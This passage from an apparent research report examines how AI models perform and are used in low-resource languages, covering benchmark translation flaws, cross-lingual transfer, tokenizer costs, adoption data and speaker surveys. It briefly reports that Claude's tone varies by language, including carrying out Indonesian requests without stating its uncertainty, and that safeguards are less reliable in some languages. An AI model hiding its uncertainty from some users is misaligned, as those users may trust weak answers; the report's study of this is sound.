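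The four Nigerian languages show the opposite pattern, which is harder to explain. Different people wrote the native questions for each language, and some wrote harder ones than others. The Isoko questions may have been easy. A native test can show that a model lacks local knowledge, but it is a poor way to rank languages.

Translated tests allow such rankings only if the questions keep their meaning in translation. One question in *Global PIQA* depended on the difference between melting sugar and dissolving it. At least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both, so the organisers dropped the question from every version. Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east and west, so its version lacks two more questions. Urhobo has three colour terms, for red, white and black, so its translator borrowed words for blue and yellow. A model that gets such a question wrong because of an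 unusual loan word may still understand ordinary Urhobo well.

Translation errors in a test can also make a model seem less accurate in one language than another when it isn't. MGSM, a widely used set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, contained enough errors that researchers issued a corrected version in 2025.

English is heavily overrepresented even in multilingual benchmarks, according to a survey of more than 2,000 of them by Alibaba researchers, described in Tech Brew's *Studies explore challenges of AI for low-resource languages*. Earlier research cited in *Global PIQA* found that results from locally adapted tests agree better with people's judgements of a model than results from translated tests do.

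### Whether the gap is closing

A model that improves at everything will also improve in Swahili, so comparing scores from two different years doesn't show whether models have become better at transferring knowledge from one language to another. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's open models. On a test of factual recall, the larger model answered 25.4% of translated questions correctly and the smaller one 18.0%. But the larger model was also better in the original languages, and both transferred about the same share of their knowledge.

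A small gap between a model's scores in English and in other languages can mean that it does badly in all of them. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters did badly on one exam even in English, so its scores in other languages were only 2.7 points lower. The version with 27 billion parameters scored 6.4 points lower in other languages than in English.

Bajpai and colleagues therefore measured transfer question by question:

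1. They asked a model each question ten times in the original language, usually English, and ten times in each of the others.
2. They recorded the share of correct answers in the original language (s) and the average share in the others (t).
3. They fitted the line t = m × s through all the questions. The slope, m, is the model's score, and 1 means that it does equally well in every language.

If a model answers a question correctly eight times out of ten in English and six times out of ten in other languages, the results for that question suggest a slope of 0.75.

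Among 20 models released between 2024 and 2026, the median slope on the corrected mathematics problems rose from 0.90 for older models to 0.97 for newer ones. On an exam that mixes knowledge and reasoning, in 28 languages besides English, it rose from 0.75 to 0.93. Factual recall showed no such improvement.

The recall test covers facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, with questions in 11 others. Slopes averaged 0.79 between languages that share a script and 0.62 between languages that don't. Script made almost no difference in the other two tests. A model that can do arithmetic in English can evidently do it in Bengali, but it may not recall a fact it learned from a Hebrew article when someone asks in Indonesian.

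Bajpai and colleagues picked the group of newer models that best fitted a separate line, which makes a finding of progress more likely, though they report that a strict split by date gave the same result. Newer models may also have seen the test questions during training. With those reservations, the evidence agrees with Anthropic's figures. The gap in exams and mathematics is closing fast, and the best models have nearly closed it for languages such as Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Translation has also improved in some languages with much less text. GPT-5.5 scored clearly higher than GPT-5 in Quechua, Fijian and Dzongkha. Nobody has published comparable earlier scores for Ekpeye, Idoma and most other small languages, so the trend in those languages is unknown.

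### Harder tasks and smaller models

Results from Southeast Asia in late 2026 also show a small gap for the strongest models. In *DeepSEA* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 in English and 96.4 in low-resource languages on mathematics, and 86.5 and 86.1 on science. Models with published weights, which anyone can download and run, fell much further behind. On a measure of translation errors that runs from 0 (best) to 25, the best proprietary models scored 3.5 in low-resource languages, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored 6.1, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion scored 14.8.

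Both of those are old models, but newer ones have the same problem. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters was the best downloadable model tested in *Global PIQA*. On the translated questions, it averaged 91.0% in high-resource languages, 75.0% in low-resource ones and 60.5% in the languages of sub-Saharan Africa. A hospital that has to keep patients' data on its own computers can't use Gemini 3.1 Pro and may have to accept Gemma's larger gap between languages.

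Gaps also tend to appear as tasks get more complicated. *XLGoBench* (2026) tested models in English and six other languages on puzzles that require following a procedure, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The simplest versions showed no gap. On the harder ones, the gaps were largest in Tamil and Telugu.

Small differences in accuracy between languages also seem to grow when models work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time in English and 98% of the time in another language, a difference too small to notice on an exam. After 20 steps, it will have made no mistakes in 82% of the English tasks and 67% of the tasks in the other language, a difference of 15 points.

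*OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) translated a set of agent tasks into ten languages and gave each agent three attempts at every task. On a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate was 14.0 points lower in these languages than in English. The gap was 9.1 points when a task counted as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 8.8, and 17.5 points when all three had to succeed. Claude could do many of the tasks in other languages but did them less reliably, which matters to anyone who lets it book a journey or fill in a form unsupervised. Poor translations might account for part of the gap, although it stayed about the same when the researchers used a different model to translate the tasks.

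### Understanding, writing and speech

A multiple-choice test doesn't show whether a model can write a decent sentence in a language, because the model only has to understand the question and name a letter. Mukherjee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 translated into English better than from English. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* found that translating from English or French into African languages was notably harder for models than the other tasks it examined.

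*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* does test writing, using round-trip translation. Each text is translated through four languages, and a second model compares the final English version with the original. The second model deducts 1 point for slightly awkward wording, 5 for a serious change of meaning and 25 for lost or invented content. A text passes if it keeps at least 80 of its 100 points.

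| Languages, in order | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian, Hungarian, German, Polish | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Punjabi | 95.5% | 90.0% |
| Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish, Lithuanian | 95.5% | 61.5% |
| Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | 78.5% | 60.0% |
| Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | 40.0% | 4.0% |

These pass rates understate the quality of single translations because errors build up over the sequence. Four of the five steps in the last sequence are translations into or out of Quechua or Guarani. If the errors were independent, a pass rate of 40% would mean that very roughly 80% of texts pass each of those four steps. The method can also miss bad writing, because an awkward or overly formal Guarani sentence may translate back into good English. Dufter and colleagues conceded a similar limitation for their word vectors.

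Models had the most trouble with slang and other informal language. Averaged over all the models and sequences, 31% of informal texts passed, compared with 62% of texts that tested basic meaning. Models that reasoned at length before translating often did worse on informal texts, possibly by overcomplicating them. People who type to a chatbot in their own language often write informally, so exam scores may overstate how well the models work for them.

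The study also compared the scores of six open models (three models in two versions each) with the votes of users who had judged their answers in seven large languages. Neither a translated mathematics test nor a knowledge test written in local languages predicted which models people preferred. Their rank correlations with the votes were −0.09 and −0.26, while that of round-trip translation was 0.94. Six models are too few to establish much. Still, when the researchers read one model's wrong answers on the two tests, they found that most contained errors of logic or fact rather than misreadings of the question.

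*Global PIQA* provides some evidence of how well models write in much smaller languages. Native speakers changed an average of 25 characters per question in Gemini's draft translations, but 274 in Ekpeye, 209 in Idoma and 132 in Urhobo. Models also do badly on the translated questions in these three languages, so their difficulties there are not limited to writing.

All of these scores are for text. A voice assistant must also recognise speech and pronounce its answer, and it can fail at either step in a language that the model reads well. Fable 5.2 scored 98.5% in Yoruba on typed questions, which is very little evidence of whether a spoken conversation would work for a Yoruba speaker who can't read.

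### Different answers to the same question

A model can give different answers to the same question in different languages, even when it understands the question in each. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an article by the Korea AI Safety Institute and the United Nations Development Programme, describes research which found that LLMs favour sources in the language of the question. A model asked a question in a low-resource language will often rely on the few documents it has in that language, and generally turns to English or another high-resource language only if it finds none.

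Suppose a farmer in Kinshasa asks a model in Lingala how to store a pesticide, and there are two web pages on the subject in Lingala and several hundred in French. The answer may depend entirely on the two Lingala pages, one of which could be a bad machine translation. If the farmer's neighbour asks in French, the answer will draw on much better material. Favouring pages in the language of the question isn't always harmful, since a local page is more likely to include which shops sell the product or which rules apply. But the farmer can't easily tell when the Lingala pages are the better source.

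If a model mostly uses web pages in the language of the question, searching the web will help least in the languages where the model's own factual knowledge is most limited. This weakens Bajpai and colleagues' argument that their stalled test matters less in practice because models can now search for facts.

According to *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude's tone and the values it expresses vary by language. Claude tends to be warm and reassuring in Hindi, rigorous and ready to challenge the user in English and Russian, and brief and deferential in Arabic. In Indonesian, it tends to carry out a request without mentioning its own uncertainty. A user who isn't warned of uncertainty may trust a weak answer more than an English speaker would.

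### Languages without tests, and safety

More than 5,000 documented languages appear in none of the nine test collections that Massoud and Ahmadi checked, nor in *ChiKhaPo*, the test of single-word translation.

Models probably serve untested languages worse than tested ones. Writing a test requires speakers with the time and training, and languages with such speakers usually have more text as well. A benchmark's average score is therefore a poor guide to performance in other languages, however many languages the benchmark includes.

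Song and colleagues report that safeguards also work less reliably in some low-resource languages, but they give no measurement. They add that most low-resource languages still can't be tested systematically for safety. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finds that evaluations of the most dangerous capabilities are concentrated in English. In February 2026, the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments recognised the need for evaluations in under-represented languages.

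### Why some languages take more tokens

AI companies charge programmers for each token a model reads or writes, so the tokenizer affects the price before the model has done anything. Many tokenizers learn their list of tokens by a method called byte-pair encoding:

1. The program starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text.
2. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text and adds the pair to its list as a new token.
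3. It repeats this, joining ever longer pieces, until the list is full. Current lists mostly have between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens.

If most of the sample is English, the tokenizer joins the letters of "the" early, and even fairly rare English words become single tokens. If Amharic is rare in the sample, few of its three-byte letters and almost none of its words occur often enough to become single tokens, so one letter may take up to three tokens, as in Santali. GPT-5's tokenizer uses an average of 1.22 tokens for an English word and 8.97 for an Amharic one.

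### What three times as many tokens cost

Suppose a paragraph is 100 tokens long in English and 300 in another language, and a user sends a question and gets an answer, each the length of that paragraph. The price is $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the speed is 50 tokens a second, and the context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) is 128,000 tokens.

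| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per paragraph | 100 | 300 |
| Fee for one question and answer | $0.00125 | $0.00375 |
| Fee for a million of them | $1,250 | $3,750 |
| Time to write the answer | 2 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Paragraphs that fit in the context window | 1,280 | 426 |

The fee is trivial for one person but significant for a service that answers millions of questions. The smaller context affects everyone. The beginning of a long conversation drops out of the context three times sooner, and a programmer can supply only a third as much background material, such as crop prices or clinic guidelines.

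The difference in fees is smaller for models that reason before they answer. The round-trip study found that open models nearly always reason in English, whatever the language of the question. Bajpai and colleagues found that Gemini models' reasoning was about 5% longer for mathematics in languages other than English, and 15 to 20% longer for most other tasks. If the model in the example uses 1,000 tokens of English reasoning for the English question and 1,150 for the other one, the fees are $0.01125 and $0.01525. The second user then pays about 1.4 times as much instead of three times, though the answer itself still takes three times as long to write.

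### Measured token counts

Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same content could take up to about 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. In a study of 22 languages that same year, Ahia and colleagues showed that such differences directly raised fees and filled more of the context window. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) cites both studies.

Somide tested 11 current tokenizers on professional translations of the same sentences into 19 African languages. All of them used more tokens per word in every African language than in English. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the median was 1.88 times the English figure. The table shows tokens per word as a multiple of the English figure for four tokenizers.

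| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| Bambara in the N'Ko script | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.73 |

Script affects the number of tokens per word more than anything else. Bambara, a language of Mali, takes 8.92 times as many tokens per word as English when written in N'Ko, but 1.98 times as many in the Latin alphabet. Nigerian Pidgin, which shares most of its vocabulary with English, took 1.03 times as many as English in a separate collection of news.

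The translations have the same meaning but different numbers of words, so Somide isn't quite right to treat these ratios as the extra cost of saying the same thing. One Zulu word can express what takes several words in English. If a Zulu translation has 70 words for every 100 in English, the measured tokens-per-word ratio of 2.26 means the whole text has only about 1.6 times as many tokens as the English. The published ratios therefore overstate the extra cost for languages with long words and understate it for any that use more words than English.

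The same applies to the fees calculated from them, though the differences between languages are too large to disappear. Somide priced a service that handles a million exchanges a month, each with 1,000 words in and 1,000 words out. With GPT-5's tokenizer and the prices used above, the service would cost about $183,000 a year in English, $339,000 in Yoruba and $1.35 million in Amharic. A context window of 128,000 tokens would hold about 105,000 English words or 14,000 Amharic ones. Song and colleagues give a lower maximum for low-resource languages in general, five times the cost of English.

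More tokens don't necessarily mean worse answers. Across 15 African languages, Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between the token ratio and the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older model. Amharic averaged 59% on three tests despite its very high ratio, while Wolof, with a ratio of only 1.52, averaged 37%. The amount of training text probably matters much more. The tokenizer comes with the model, so these results don't support Somide's conclusion that programmers can switch to a more efficient tokenizer without worrying about quality. A programmer who leaves GPT-5 for Gemma 4 to save tokens may get better or worse answers in Amharic.

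### Fairer tokenizers

Newer tokenizers show that much of the extra cost is avoidable. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged the token list from 128,000 to about 200,000 and used ten times as much text in languages other than English. The average ratio for Amharic and Tigrinya, which are written in the Ethiopic script, fell from 9.26 to 3.24. For Gemma 4, which has a list of 262,000 tokens, the ratio is 2.65.

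A longer list doesn't help a script that is missing from the sample. Gemma 4 has the longest list of the 11 tokenizers but does no better in N'Ko than GPT-4's tokenizer, which has the shortest list. Qwen 3 has only 152,000 tokens but a lower N'Ko ratio, 5.96, presumably because its sample contained some N'Ko. Aya Expanse, which the company Cohere built specifically for many languages, has 255,000 tokens but still averages 3.00 across the African languages, compared with 2.38 for Gemma 4.

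Which tokenizer is more efficient also depends on the language. For African languages in the Latin alphabet, GPT-5's tokenizer averages 1.79 and Gemma 4's averages 1.99, so a Hausa or Yoruba service would use slightly fewer tokens with GPT-5. A longer token list also makes the model larger, since each token needs its own row of parameters. In a model that uses 4,096 numbers per token, 262,000 tokens take up about 1.1 billion parameters, compared with 0.4 billion for 100,000 tokens. That is a small share of a very large model but a large share of one meant to run on a phone.

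Somide estimates that adding 10,000 to 50,000 tokens for African scripts and word endings could lower the N'Ko ratio to between 2 and 3, but did not build such a tokenizer.

For now, the easiest way to save money is to switch models. By Somide's estimate, the Amharic service that costs $1.35 million a year with GPT-5 would cost about $49,500 with Gemma 4, because Gemma 4's tokenizer produces about a third as many tokens and the price per token is about a ninth as high. Programmers can't compare Claude or Gemini as fully. Anthropic and Google let them count the tokens in a text but don't publish the tokenizers, so programmers can't see how they split an Amharic word.

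## Who uses AI, and what local-language services achieve

A model's weakness in a language disadvantages its speakers only if they would otherwise have used the model and gained from it. The World Bank argued in an August 2026 article that scarce web text in the languages of poorer countries makes AI less accurate, and so less useful in places where information is hard to get. That is plausible, but the article gave no evidence on how people use AI or what they gain from it. Usage data can test the first part of the argument by showing whether people in countries whose languages AI handles poorly use it less than their income and internet access would predict.

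### Use by country

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product in a given period. It bases the estimates on anonymised data from its own software, adjusted for the local mix of devices, internet access and population. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports a worldwide share of 17.8% for the first quarter of 2026. The worldwide share rose to 18.8% in the second quarter, with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 33.0% in the United States, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next update.

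| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the North and the South as widening, since use in the North has grown more than twice as fast in percentage points. Proportionally, use has grown at nearly the same rate in both, and people in the North have consistently been about 1.75 to 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the South.

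A good part of the gap in AI use comes from internet access, which reaches 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI use by internet access gives roughly 31% of connected people in the North and 23% in the South, so the North-to-South ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.3. Electricity and digital skills are also scarcer in the South. None of these figures isolates the effect of language.

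The poorest countries are much further behind than the average for the South. Mahler and colleagues report that in May 2025, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries, 8 times as often as those in lower-middle-income countries, and 3 times as often as those in upper-middle-income countries. Visits exaggerate the gap in user numbers if ChatGPT users in rich countries also visit more often, and counting one product misses people who use another, as many do in China. But even by measures that cover several products, less than 10% of working-age people use AI in most of sub-Saharan Africa.

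Many people in low-income countries couldn't use a chatbot much even if it worked perfectly in their language. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) counts 2.2 billion people offline. For those in low-income countries who could connect, five gigabytes of mobile data costs more than 15% of the average person's total budget, according to Mahler and colleagues, and food already takes up about 60%. Fewer than 5% of people there used basic digital services such as email and web search in 2023.

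Sources also disagree about whether poorer countries are catching up. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries seemed to shrink in ChatGPT data for 2024 and 2025 but grew in Microsoft's more recent data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the number of users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in the least developed countries. Part of the disagreement may come from how people measure the gap. As with the model counts on Hugging Face, the number of users can grow by a larger percentage in poorer countries while the absolute gap widens.

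### Separating language from income and access

Countries where people mainly speak low-resource languages tend to be poor, so a simple comparison can't show what language contributes. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, used Microsoft's estimates for 147 economies to separate the two:

1. They sorted languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups, using the amount of text in FineWeb2 as a guide.
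2. They labelled each country by its dominant language, which GPT-5 picked out of the country's entry in the CIA World Factbook.
3. From income per person, electricity, internet access and the age of the population, they estimated the probability, p, that a country with those characteristics would be a low-resource-language country.
4. They gave more weight to the comparison countries that most resembled the low-resource ones.
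5. They fitted a model that predicts AI use from the language label and the same four characteristics, then compared its predictions for the low-resource countries with and without the label.

The usual weight for a comparison country in step 4 is p / (1 − p). A poor country with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and a rich one with p = 0.1 gets 0.11. The poor country counts 36 times as much, so the comparison is no longer mainly between countries like Malawi and countries like Norway.

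In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people in the low-resource countries used AI, compared with 21.3% elsewhere, a gap of 11.4 percentage points. Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age reduces the gap to 2.1 points, so these factors account for more than four fifths of it. In the adjusted calculation, AI use in the low-resource countries was 10.0% and would have been an estimated 12.1% without the language disadvantage.

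Actual use is 10.0%, which is 2.1 percentage points below the 12.1% that the model predicts. Misra and colleagues describe this remaining gap as about 20%, which is its size relative to actual use. Relative to predicted use, the gap is about 17%.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.8 points. Three other statistical methods gave gaps between 1.7 and 2.3 points, but two of their intervals just included zero. The weighting adds to the imprecision because few countries count for much in the comparison, so the comparison group carried only as much information as 21 equally weighted countries would. For 2024 the estimated gap was 1.2 points, with an interval that included zero, and the change between the two years was not significant.

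### What could still explain the gap

The study does not control for education, literacy or digital skills. Two countries can have the same income and internet access but very different literacy rates, and people who read comfortably will find a chatbot easier to use in any language. If literacy is lower in the low-resource countries than in similar comparison countries, the estimated effect of language will include the effect of literacy. Differences in the price of mobile data could bias the estimate in the same way.

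The country labels are another problem. Chad and the Democratic Republic of Congo count as high-resource because their label is based on French, although many people there speak other languages at home. Benin is also labelled high-resource, but Côte d'Ivoire, where French is also the official language, is labelled low-resource. The weighting makes this worse, because poor countries get the most weight in the comparison group and several of them are there only because of a former colonial language. If most of their people are poorly served, the comparison group's AI use is lower than it would be with accurate labels, and the study understates the effect of language. Misra and colleagues tried other ways of labelling countries and found similar or larger effects.

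The usage figures are least reliable for the countries that matter most here. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), which describes Microsoft's method, gives Tanzania and Uganda the same figure, 6.37%, because Microsoft had too little data from either country and used a regional estimate instead. Tajikistan and Turkmenistan share a figure for the same reason. A regional estimate can't show how a country's own language affects use. Microsoft also uses internet access to calculate AI use, and the language study uses internet access as a control, so an error in a country's internet figure affects both the AI-use figure and the control.

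The study measured how much text a language has but not how well AI products work in it. Countries whose languages have little text online also have fewer websites worth reading, and people there may be less used to looking things up online. They might therefore use AI less even if the models were excellent. The evidence supports a modest language-related gap in use, and poor model quality probably causes some of it.

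India is a useful check because it has many languages and many people who don't speak English. Anthropic's *India Country Brief* (2026), which draws on about a million conversations with Claude from one week of November 2025, ranks India second in the world in total use but 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person. That is about what India's income would predict, so there is no obvious shortfall for language to explain. However, 45.2% of India's tasks were in software, the highest share of any country, and over half of its use came from four states with large technology industries. Many of these users probably work in English. Anthropic gives no breakdown by language, so the figures can't show how many Hindi or Bengali speakers tried Claude and gave up, or never tried it.

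### Which languages people type in

When a model is weak in their own language, people can write to it in another language. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) examined 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. They sampled up to 250 regular users in each of 227 countries and territories and used GlotLID to identify the language of each conversation. They then compared the share of users who mainly wrote in English with the estimated share of the population who know English.

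In most of Europe and the Americas, the share of Copilot users who wrote mainly in English was smaller than the share of the population who knew English, while in Africa and Asia it was larger. African languages were almost absent.

People also tended to use AI more in languages that models handled better. On a difficult multilingual exam, 15 language models averaged 64.6% in the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1% in those of Asia and Oceania, and 41.3% in five African languages. Languages with scores below about 65% were generally used with AI less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that level, use rose with the score.

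This pattern could arise because people switch to English when the model handles their own language badly. It could also arise because people who took up a chatbot in 2024 were probably better educated than their neighbours and more likely to know English. School is another possible cause. Schoolwork was the most common use in most countries, and its share tended to be larger in poorer countries (a rank correlation of −0.64 with income). In many African countries, secondary schools teach in English or French, so a pupil would ask for help with homework in that language however good the model was in Yoruba or Wolof. Daepp and Slaughter say that their study can't establish causes.

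Their data are also old. In their Copilot sample, Arabic was used less than a hundredth as often as English. By June 2026, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were the three leading languages other than English on ChatGPT, and OpenAI reported that more than half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English. English no longer dominates as it did in the Copilot sample, but the two samples differ too much to measure a trend, because one took similar numbers of people from each country and the other covers all adult users on individual plans.

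Among languages with at least a million active ChatGPT users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in share since July 2023. Burmese is one of Stanford HAI's examples of a low-resource language, so at least a million people now use ChatGPT mainly in a language with little training text. This suggests that some speakers of such languages will use the models before they work as well as they do in English. However, the threshold of a million users excludes most languages, and a large percentage increase is easier from a small base.

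### Whether better models bring more users

If poor quality in their language keeps people from using AI, use should rise when models get better at that language. Microsoft sees signs of this in Asia, which had 12 of the 15 countries where AI use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

AI use grew fastest in South Korea, where the share of people using it rose by 43% over that period and had reached 40.6% by the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft links the early part of the rise to GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean than earlier models. Its *Global AI Adoption 2025* also credits government policy and new features that appealed to consumers. All three came at about the same time, so the Korean figures can't show how much each contributed.

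Better language support isn't necessary for fast growth either. AI use rose by 25.5% in Uzbekistan, and by similar amounts in El Salvador (25.7%) and Russia (24.6%). Models already handled Spanish and Russian well, so better language support is unlikely to explain much of the growth in those two countries.

AI models have closed the exam gap between Japanese and English, but AI use in Japan remains fairly low. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50% on a general knowledge exam in Japanese and 70% in English. On a harder version, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. Yet only 24.7% of working-age people in Japan used AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 33.0% in the United States and nearly half in France. Japan is rich and almost everyone there is online, so factors other than income, internet access and how well a model handles the language can also limit use.

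Daepp and Slaughter suggest a better test that treats the release of an improved model as a natural experiment. Suppose a new model is much better in Hausa but hardly better in English. If use then rises by 6 percentage points among Hausa speakers in a Nigerian city and by 4 points among English speakers in the same city, the extra 2 points are a reasonable estimate of the effect of better Hausa. The comparison removes the effects of new features, advertising and cheaper mobile data, as long as these affect both groups equally.

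### From a worse model to a lost benefit

None of these usage studies measured harvests, health or what pupils learned, and more use doesn't necessarily mean more benefit. A pupil who asks Copilot about fractions may learn to do them or just copy the answer, and both count as use for schooling.

How many people lose out because a model is bad at their language depends on how many are online and how many can use another language the model handles better. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, most of whom speak Lingala, and 660 are online, close to the average rate for the Global South. If 60% of those 660 can comfortably use French, 396 people can already use the model in a language it handles better. The other 264 depend on the model's Lingala. Improving it would help those 264 most, make things easier for some of the 396, and do nothing directly for the 340 who are offline.

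Those 264 people are likely to be poorer and less educated than the French speakers, since people often learn French at school. The people offline are probably poorer still. A national average can therefore hide a large loss in a group that has few other sources of advice. Speaking a second language is also a partial solution at best, because someone may read French well enough to follow the news but struggle to describe a child's symptoms in it.

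Some services need less language than a chatbot. Mahler and colleagues give the example of farming apps that identify a crop disease from a photograph and do the main analysis on the phone, which uses less mobile data. Such an app can diagnose the disease whatever language the farmer speaks, but it has to explain the treatment in a language the farmer understands. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues more generally that countries can't just import AI tools, but have to adapt them to local languages and institutions.

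For someone with no other source of advice, a weak tool may still be better than none. Whether it is depends on how often it is right and on what a mistake costs. Suppose a correct answer is worth b to the user, a wrong one does harm h, and the tool is right with probability a. If the user would otherwise have no advice and acts on every answer, the tool does more good than harm on average when:

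a × b > (1 − a) × h

| Share of answers that are right | The tool helps on average if a wrong answer costs less than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 times the value of a right one |
| 80% | 4 times |
| 95% | 19 times |
| 99% | 99 times |

A tool that is right 80% of the time could be worth having for advice on when to plant beans, where a mistake might ruin part of one crop. It would be dangerous for drug doses, where one wrong answer can do far more harm than four right ones do good. If the user could ask a nurse instead, the tool has to do better than the nurse. This reasoning applies when users can't tell which answers are wrong, as is often the case in low-resource languages, where Mukherjee and colleagues found that models produce bad output much more often than they refuse.

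Machine translation can harm people who never chose to use it. If a program changes a date in an asylum seeker's statement, an official may take the mismatch with another document for a lie. In a clinic, a missing "not" can reverse an instruction about a medicine. Such errors are usually found only if someone who knows both languages compares the translation with the original, and few people can do that for a rare language. Reported cases can prove that a kind of harm happens, but a language with few reports may still have many errors. To estimate how often harm occurs, researchers would need to check a random sample of translations and find out what happened to the people affected.

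### What a trial of language alone would need

A trial that gives some farmers an assistant in their own language and others nothing can show whether the service works, but not how much the language contributes, because the farmers with the assistant also get advice that the others don't. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would have to recruit people who speak two languages and randomly assign them to use the assistant in one or the other, keeping the model, subject matter and phones the same. A third group without an assistant would show whether the less effective version is still better than none.

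Such a trial needs far more people than a simple test of the service. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average success rate of the two groups and d is the difference between their rates. Suppose 30% of farmers store their pesticide safely without an assistant, 50% do with a French one, and 55% with a Lingala one. Comparing the French assistant with no assistant takes about 100 farmers per group. Comparing the two assistants takes about 1,600 per group, because the difference is a quarter as large.

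Even that trial would leave out the people who depend most on Lingala. A French assistant is little use to someone who speaks no French, so the trial could measure the difference only for bilingual people, who lose the least when the Lingala version is bad. For people who speak only Lingala, the useful comparisons are between a good Lingala assistant and a bad one, and between either one and the help they have now. Researchers could make the first comparison by giving one group an older model and the other a newer one, provided the two differ mainly in how well they handle Lingala.

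## What speakers report, and what they and others propose

Usage figures can show whether people use a service, and trials can show whether it helps them, but neither can show whether they would have chosen it. A few research teams have asked speakers directly, and the answers differ greatly between languages with millions of speakers and languages that few people still speak.

### Surveys of speakers

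Indonesia has more than 700 regional languages besides Indonesian. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues, 2025) reports a late 2024 survey with 811 valid responses from speakers of 70 of these languages. Respondents rated how important six technologies were for their own language. Scores range from 0, if everyone answered "not important", to 1, if everyone answered "very important".

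| Technology | Score |
|---|---|
| Search and other information retrieval | 0.860 |
| Machine translation | 0.771 |
| Grammar checking | 0.696 |
| Text to speech | 0.684 |
| Speech to text | 0.678 |
| Digital assistants | 0.664 |

The translation score is only roughly comparable with the others, because the researchers worded that question differently. The most common translation request was from the regional language into Indonesian. Digital assistants, the closest thing on the list to a chatbot, came last. Unfamiliarity may explain part of this, since the score was about 0.70 among people familiar with assistants and 0.51 among the rest.

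About 93% of respondents were excited by AI, 36% had concerns, and only 11% opposed the use of public text or recordings to build tools for regional languages. Speakers of threatened languages gave all six technologies higher scores than average, but the 17 speakers of nearly extinct languages gave lower scores to everything except search. An official told the researchers that the Beilel community had turned down government offers to revive its language, which only five pairs of siblings still partly understand.

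The researchers distributed the survey as an online form in Indonesian through teachers, academics, journalists and language groups. More than four fifths of the respondents had been to university. People such as farmers who speak only a regional language and have no smartphone had almost no chance of taking part, yet they would gain most from search or translation in that language.

Other surveys miss the same kind of person. Researchers for Meta's translation project, *No Language Left Behind* (2022), interviewed 44 speakers of low-resource languages, many of whom lived abroad and 17 of whom worked in technology. *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs* (2022) recruited speakers of creole languages through Twitter and Reddit and found that some did not want the technology at all. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024) had 37 respondents, and those most fluent in the local prestige language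 were the least interested. Recruiting on social media probably brings in many such people, so the survey may understate demand.

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, is a very different case. In *Should AI be used with the Cherokee language?*, Davin, Dornburg and Francis (2026) report a survey of 91 elders, speakers, other tribal members and learners at a community celebration in June 2026. Opponents of using generative AI to teach Cherokee outnumbered supporters four to one. Their most common written objection was that data centres harm the environment. Others feared that AI would distort the language, or that companies would charge people for what the community had taught the software. One respondent proposed that the tribe train a small model and run it on its own servers. The question covered only teaching and learning, and people who attend a Cherokee celebration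 may care more than most about how children learn the language, so the result doesn't show that Cherokee people would refuse AI for other purposes.

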